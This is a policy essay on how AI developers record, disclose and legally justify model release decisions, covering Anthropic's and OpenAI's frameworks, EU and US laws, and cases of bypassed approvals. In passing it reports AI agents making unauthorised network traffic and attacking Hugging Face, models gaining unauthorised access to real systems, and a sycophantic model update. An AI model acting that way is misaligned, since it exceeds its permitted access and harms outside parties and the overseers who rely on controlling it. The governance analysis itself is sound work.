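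A Risk Report can miss a release because it describes the situation on a single coverage date, up to 30 days before publication. The coverage date for the August report was July 15. With up to six months between reports, a model released on July 16 might not have appeared in one until February. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model before the next coverage date, it might never have appeared. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, but many releases won't meet that test.

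A Risk Report assesses whether the risks are acceptable as of the coverage date, but someone investigating a release wants to know what the approvers knew on the day they signed. The required review of past decisions covers only internal deployments. Anthropic may analyse similar models together, and readers can't always tell which model a passage is about. The August report calls one model simply "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi could only guess whether it was specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release.

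Anthropic has also written reports on single models, which come closer to a release record. It found that the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview was very low but higher than for earlier models, and concluded that it would need to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. Such a finding about a named model is useful, but Anthropic said its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 would come out shortly after that model's launch, so the public could not use it to question the release decision beforehand.

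### What Anthropic removes, and who sees the original

Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from a Risk Report for reasons such as legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The company must mark each cut in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. Readers can therefore see where something is missing, but sometimes learn little else about it. In the contents list of its February report, for example, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]".

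At least 200 employees receive the whole report, and they can object if they think too much has been cut from the public version. An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the cuts are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the cuts are that extensive. A heavily cut report about less capable models needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one. The Trust did not ask for one in August, as both TNW and thezvi point out.

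METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive other non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold on July 15.

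Outside checking should reveal disagreements like this one. METR published it on November 5, sixteen weeks after the coverage date, too late to affect decisions about those models in July. The disagreement also shows how much judgement goes into deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Whether outside review is compulsory depends on Anthropic making that kind of judgement about its own models.

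A full external review must also assess whether the stated reasons for the redactions are good, whether the redactions balance secrecy and openness fairly, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point the reviewer disputes. Readers can't assess this themselves, so it may be the reviewer's most useful contribution.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the August report. According to TNW, the model read about an incident that Anthropic had removed from the public version, judged it important, and thought Anthropic could publish it in some form. To Anthropic's credit, this criticism became public. But a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models covered in the report, and a human reviewer has more standing to insist on an answer.

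Anthropic set all these rules itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time. Staff and outside reviewers can at least compare each report with the rules in force when Anthropic published it.

### What OpenAI promises to record

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports the SAG receives, what the SAG decides and why. But the SAG only advises the chief executive, who makes the decision, and the framework doesn't specifically require a record of the reasons if the chief executive rejects its recommendation.

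For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category of danger, its reasoning for the decision, and any other decisive information. For models above a "High" threshold, it promises to add information about the safeguards. OpenAI could publish its reasoning without revealing that the SAG had advised against the release. It may also redact or summarise what it publishes, and unlike Anthropic, it does not promise to mark each cut.

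Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI keeps the Model Report and the written justification for accepting a model's risks. It publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the public could learn both the danger and one of the main conditions on the release. OpenAI had announced beforehand that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. On September 3, 2026, the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

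OpenAI (2026) has since changed the Astra system card. It recorded in the card's change log on September 22 that it had updated some alignment tests and added the new results. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new product that uses Astra to run always-on agents. A dated log is good practice because readers can see that the card has changed since launch. But always-on agents are a new use of the model, and OpenAI didn't name anyone in the log entry as having approved it.

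The table compares what the two companies' rules require. A particular document may contain more.

| Document | Names the approver | Gives reasons | Reports dissent | States conditions | Says when approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Not required | Yes | Not required; internal criticism goes to the board and the Trust | Describes safeguards; later reports cover noteworthy changes | Not required |
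| OpenAI: SAG record | Not required for the final decision | The SAG's reasons | Not required | Any that the SAG recommends | Not required |
| OpenAI: system card or similar disclosure | Not required | Yes | Not required | Safeguards, for models above "High" | Not required |
| OpenAI: written justification for accepting a risk | Not required | Yes | Not required | Yes | No date, but lists conditions under which the justification may fail |

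Both companies record the reasons for a decision better than they record disagreement about it. This is a serious gap, because someone checking the decision learns more from an objection and the answer to it than from additional supporting evidence.

### A register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would fill much of this gap. Before acting on an important decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether it could still be stopped and undone. The company would later add what happened. The register would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

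An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary of who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how the decision turned out. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it. The company could withhold other details from the public only for a stated reason and period, and it could not hide that the record exists.

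The register would also cover earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Hundreds of these may have shaped the evidence by the time the chief executive signs a release. An entry for an AI agent that keeps running would include an owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. A release approval could also have an expiry date, but the proposal requires one only for agents.

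Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. They think this is a better measure of control than the number of releases stopped, because many stops could result from either vigilant supervisors or poor work earlier on. I expect companies would game this figure too, for instance by proposing a Monday launch and counting a move to Tuesday as a change, so the supervisor would need to read a sample of the entries.

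A record is also of little use if no one acts on it. The proposal calls for a public review after a serious failure, which would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, regardless of the outcome. Approvers judged by outcomes might behave like surgeons who turn away the sickest patients to protect their success rates. No leading developer has yet tried the whole scheme, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't show that it would work.

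### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two numbers for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

Suppose the imaginary company took 120 days to build its last model and outsiders took 40 days to check it. The next model takes 60 days to build and 50 to check. Checking has grown from a third of the building time to five-sixths, which suggests that the reviewers are falling behind. This change doesn't prove that the new model is more dangerous, since the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

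The more important measure is what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt, the serious questions about one model generation that remain unanswered when the company trains or deploys the next. A company that starts training with five such questions open carries all five forward. It should therefore publish in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

The Hugging Face attack shows why delays in checking matter. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company may release another model in that time.

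A company can manipulate both numbers by starting the building clock late or by declaring a shallow review complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep the clocks and the raw logs. Until a supervisor exists, a company could publish its own figures and the definitions behind them, which would be less reliable but better than nothing.

### A specimen record

The imaginary company could fit the main facts about a release on one page. Here, it has repeated the filter test on the correct checkpoint and is about to offer the model to the public. All names and figures are invented.

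| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer version 14 to the public as a hosted service from March 8, 2027; do not release the weights |
| What the approval covers | Checkpoint 14-C, system prompt 6, filter 3; no access to email or customers' computers |
| Evidence | Laboratory problems: 52% (limit: below 60%). Filter: 96 of 100 attempts blocked (minimum: 95) |
| Rejected evidence | An earlier filter test, with 97 attempts blocked, because it used the wrong checkpoint |
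| Not tested | Weapons requests in languages other than English |
| Auditor | Tom Hendry: evidence sound after the repeated test |
| Objection | A tester: with only 100 attempts, the filter's true success rate could be as low as about 90% |
| Answer | Accepted. Limit the release to 5,000 customers until staff have made 1,000 more attempts |
| Safety lead | Ines Duarte: first answer, refuse; final answer, approve with the customer limit |
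| Ethics board | Approved for adults, 6 votes to 1; not approved as a companion for teenagers |
| Decision owner | Ruth Adler, chief executive, March 6, 2027 |
| Risk accepted | Some weapons requests will get past the filter; the advice that got through in tests was already in textbooks |
| How to stop it | The engineer on duty can restore version 13; last tested March 2, took 20 minutes |
| Approval lapses | June 8, 2027, or earlier if the weights, prompt, filter or tools change, or someone publishes a reliable way around the filter |
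| Time to build and check | 60 days and 50 days; two questions still open |
| What happened afterwards | To be completed by April 8, 2027 |

The entries for the objection and the safety lead's two answers are the most valuable. From them, a director can learn that the release nearly didn't happen, which isn't clear from three approvals and a test score just above the minimum. The director also knows to ask in April whether staff made the 1,000 extra attempts.

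The company could publish most of this page. It might leave out the tester's identity and the untested languages, which attackers could target first. It would have no good security reason to hide Adler's name, the customer limit or the expiry date.

### Secrecy and candour

Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy than companies might want. A rival could learn something from a description of a new training method, but very little from the fact that a safety lead first refused a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that their proposals disclose how a company is governed, not how its models work. Security is a better reason for secrecy, because an accurate account of a filter's weaknesses would also help people defeat it. Companies can manage both problems by letting an outsider read the full record and marking what is missing from the public version.

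People are less likely to be candid when they know that strangers will read what they write, and product staff may slip into advertising. The change log for the Astra system card describes dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything", which is odd wording for a safety document.

A public document can still contain bad news. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi sees the Astra system card as full of warnings for careful readers. The card's lead writer, David Robinson, oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before resigning in protest at what he saw as the industry's carelessness. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Someone reading a system card would have no reason to suspect that its lead writer had such doubts about the company.

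Honest disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. After Anthropic told Congress about incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote a letter calling the disclosures "troubling on its own terms". The office pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These criticisms are fair, but a company lawyer could easily conclude from them that the next disclosure should include fewer details, such as dates.

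Lawyers may have the same effect on internal records. If a tester's written objection could become evidence in a lawsuit, a manager may suggest discussing it by phone. Approvers may also pad the record with so many standard warnings that nobody can tell which one worried them. It helps that each reviewer writes down their main reason before the meeting, and the auditor could occasionally ask reviewers in private whether the record matches what they said.

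## What does the law require before a model is deployed?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer of general-purpose AI models to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model. Most of the rules require the developer to write down a safety procedure, follow it and report the results.

The difference would matter if Ruth Adler, the imaginary company's chief executive, released the candidate model after Ines Duarte, the safety lead, had refused. If the law required the authority's consent, the release would be illegal without it, whatever the company's own rules were. If the law only required the company to follow its own published procedure, the release would be illegal if that procedure allowed Duarte to refuse a release, but legal if it only gave her the role of advising Adler. The second kind of law makes a company's promises enforceable,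 but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter covers release decisions.

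Under the code, a developer sets out beforehand how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It may go on to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The prohibition is real, but the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable. The imaginary company's filter blocked 96 of 100 weapons requests, one more than the minimum, so the company would have to explain why that margin was enough, but no official would have to accept the explanation before the launch.

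The code also divides responsibility much as the Three Lines Model does. A company has to assign four tasks: overseeing how it manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risks' owners, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. It can satisfy the code by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run the business, support and monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products, and assurance to, for example, the head of internal audit. This would keep the head of product from also being the safety lead. But the code doesn't give any of them the right to refuse a release.

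Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already completed the process. The second is for a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A small developer might well need the second exception, because few organisations can assess a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to use because they now have assessors on their premises.

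By the time a model goes on the EU market, the developer must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This is closer to a record of the approval than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has promised the public. A developer acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 working days after launch if it sends an interim version first.

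Developers must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties, and other developers have to show it another way. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, even if nobody at the AI Office has read the report.

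### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals in the state included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, which the final law leaves out. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it aimed for more transparency and acknowledged that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care.

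New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would not have needed anyone's consent to release a model, but a court could have found the release illegal even if the developer had followed its own procedure.

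That prohibition never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the act in December 2025, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry it out. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

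The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists ten subjects a developer's framework must cover. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify who carries out this review or whether that person can refuse approval. Another subject is how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the law sets no minimum, so a company could probably comply by describing a very small role for them.

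The developer must also publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Because the company can publish the report at launch, the rule doesn't guarantee outsiders time to object before the release. The company's own framework also explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so insiders judge whether the requirement applies, as they do under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

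These laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The laws would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. This duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

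The company must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for them. This assessment could be the most useful part of the act for release approvals, because an auditor might report that the safety lead has a formal veto but has never had time to read the evidence. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

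The developer chooses and pays the auditor, just as the factories in Gujarat did. Illinois forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other or to make payment depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit also tests only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. It may also take place months after the release.

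From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists the same amounts for New York. For a company with billions in revenue, such a fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a launch, though the damage from bad publicity might not be. The Illinois act doesn't expressly give any official the power to halt a release. State attorneys general can also pressure developers through lawsuits, such as California's against OpenAI, and through undertakings, such as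 those OpenAI gave when it restructured.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed for their companies, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

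The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment
- an internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
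- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The last three layers are close to the safety lead, the auditor and the board committee. But the accord describes how companies should supervise their controls, and the quoted text doesn't mention a decision to release a model. A company could set up all four layers and still release a model before receiving the auditor's report, without breaking its commitments. The board committee comes closest to having a veto, because fixing a problem sometimes requires delaying a release.

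The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether the commitments will become law.

The accord may still have had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to its commitments under the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves some questions unanswered. Those questions surely include what happens to a company that signs the accord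 but doesn't act on it.

### Voluntary tests and an emergency stop

The US government tests some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with several developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST. Developers take part voluntarily, and a poor result doesn't legally prevent a launch.

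In June 2026, an executive order added a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". In August the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details, and that they could choose whether to participate. There may be good security reasons for hiding the test questions, but customers can't tell how meaningful a pass is if the whole framework is hidden.

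The government has also shown that it can stop a model without a law on approvals. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe. Sexton concludes that the White House already has a veto over releases and uses it unpredictably.

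### Licensed private verifiers

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. There is no sign that Congress has passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private firms licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire one. The IVO would assess the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards continuously and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

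The IVO would have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is a much broader question than whether the company's evidence is sound. An IVO with excellent biologists and hackers might still have no special insight into a model's benefits.

An IVO couldn't block a release itself. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a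 person who wilfully violated one could face up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary can stop a release, but only in extreme cases. If the imaginary company's filter blocked 88 attempts instead of the promised 95, the IVO could report a weakness, but the Secretary could stop the launch only if the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

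The bill gives IVOs mixed incentives. Developers pay them, which could make them lenient. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would encourage IVOs to put objections in writing. But victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk only its licence.

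The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own safety transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, which would probably displace most of the three state laws. It would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another directive like the one against Fable 5, unless officials gave a different reason.

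| Rules | Must anyone approve? | Must an outsider review? | What must the developer file? | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the code | The developer must find the risks acceptable | Yes, with two exceptions | Safety framework and model report, to the AI Office | Yes, but the release doesn't wait for it |
| California SB 53 | No one named | No | Public framework, report at release, incident reports | Fines only |
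| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No one named | No | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315, phased in from 2027 | No one named | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | As in New York, plus the audit report | No express power; fines |
| White House accord | No one named | Yes, at no set time | Nothing | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No one named | Yes, by a licensed IVO for the largest developers | Public framework, report at release, audit and IVO reports | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

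### Should a release need official permission?

Under all the rules in the table, the developer decides how much risk the public will bear, unless an authority steps in. That is hard to defend when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and fines imposed afterwards can't undo a disaster. Sexton points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

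Mandatory approval would also help a company that wants to be careful. A developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If every developer needed permission, none could gain by skipping the wait, and the argument that a competitor will release a similar model anyway would be much weaker. This works only for developers the law covers, and a company abroad could still publish a model's weights.

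The most obvious drawback of mandatory vetting is delay. Sexton favours it but admits that government agencies can take years over a decision, while new models come out every few months. If a developer finishes a version every six weeks, and officials review one version at a time and take twelve weeks over each, then after a year the developer will have finished eight versions and the officials will have reviewed three. A version that fixes a security hole would wait in the same queue unless the law made an exception.

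The government would also need far more expertise. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If developers instead had to wait for CAISI to finish, a shortage of staff would prevent them from releasing models.

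Either kind of reviewer could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve someone else's interests. IVOs would depend on developers for their income. A government agency would be open to political pressure, and Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities to Fable 5, the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A government team would be easier to set up, but it would also be easier for a president to influence than several competing firms.

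Mandatory approval could also entrench the largest companies. A $5 million review would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. Large developers also have more say over the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs are unhappy with the White House's unpublished framework. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt them from its requirement to hire an IVO, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and left it for later legislation.

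The shortage of expertise seems the most serious of these objections, because approval from an agency that can't judge the evidence would reassure people without protecting them. This is a good reason to start with very few models. A law could require permission only when tests can't rule out the highest level of danger, and limit the agency to checking whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. With perhaps a handful of such releases a year, a well-funded team could examine each one properly, and it would be reasonable to make the developer wait for the decision.

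Someone would still have to decide which models belong in that group. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks when that classification had no legal consequences. If the classification had meant waiting for official permission, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to find that the model fell just short, so an outside evaluator would have to make that decision.

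## What happened when approvals were bypassed, overruled or disputed?

In the clearest known bypass, Microsoft gave people in India access to GPT-4 in 2022 before its joint safety board with OpenAI had evaluated the model. Later disputes have mostly been about what a company's rules meant or whether the company could change them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models on safety grounds. But no release approval applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July, because they were running in an internal test.

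The evidence for these cases varies in quality. Witnesses testified in court about the safety board, and OpenAI described its handling of Astra in its own posts. Much of the rest comes from journalists or from California's pending lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

### GPT-4 in India and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main business partner, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people reliably followed by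 the time its models became more powerful.

The New Yorker gave a harsher account in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of it, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If that is right, Microsoft knowingly overrode an objection rather than just forgetting a step. Campbell's reported testimony supports the claim that the review was missing, while the claim that OpenAI objected comes from the magazine's sources.

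OpenAI's independent directors apparently learned that the test had gone ahead without the review only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey.

Hagey also describes conflicting accounts of whether the legal department had said that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, didn't need the joint board's review. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that it had. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so. One of the two men may have misremembered a conversation. A short written ruling, signed by whoever made it, would have prevented the confusion.

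Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, later said in a podcast interview that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", Silicon UK reported. She also said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. In sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

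The joint board's basic weakness was that Microsoft already had the model and controlled Bing, so it could start the test whether or not the board had met. A company can reduce this risk by building the approval into its software. At the imaginary company, the system that releases version 14 to the public could block the release until there is a signed approval for checkpoint 14-C. An engineer with enough access could still get around the check, but would have to do it deliberately and would leave a trace.

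### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman called it the company's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore needed safeguards before release, and it listed several, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities (Fortune, 2026).

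The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these were not enough. It read the framework as also requiring specific safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model might do without anyone asking for it. Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53, California's AI safety law. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so the disagreement about OpenAI's wording was also about whether it had acted legally.

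OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process (Fortune, 2026).

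OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's defence, because a model might work for an hour while a programmer watches and still be unable to work alone for a week. But it shows how much depended on where OpenAI drew the line between the two, and on the tests it used to decide which side the model was on.

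The timing of OpenAI's clarification is more troubling than the interpretation, because OpenAI published it with the release that depended on it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was explaining its existing rule or loosening it to allow the release.

Suppose the imaginary company's filter blocks 92 of 100 attempts, three short of the minimum, and five of the eight successful attacks are in Swahili. If staff then decide that the rule only ever applied to English, the filter has blocked 92 of 95 attempts, or 97%, and passes. They may honestly remember the rule that way. They would be much easier to believe if they had written that limit down before the test, or if the auditor had to agree to any new interpretation that turns a fail into a pass.

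By September, OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's tool use in its public products for misalignment, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. The Midas Project had wanted broadly this kind of protection in February, but the Hugging Face attack is a more likely reason for the change than the group's complaint.

### Commitments that changed

Anthropic's best-known dispute of this kind began with a commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in that version and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

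Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time of the release that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures and no longer required Anthropic to define the next level in advance.

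After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article but still said that part of the promise was missing. In 2023, Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. The 2025 policy described the dangerous abilities only in broad terms.

Anthropic seems to have complied with the policy in force when it released the model, so it changed a commitment rather than bypassing an approval. It had also ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4, which it could do by comparing the model with those broad descriptions, but the missing tests would have made that judgement easier to check. Readers could find the change in a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's list of policy versions, though the list itself didn't explicitly mention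 it. A company that drops a safety promise should announce this at least as prominently as it announced the promise.

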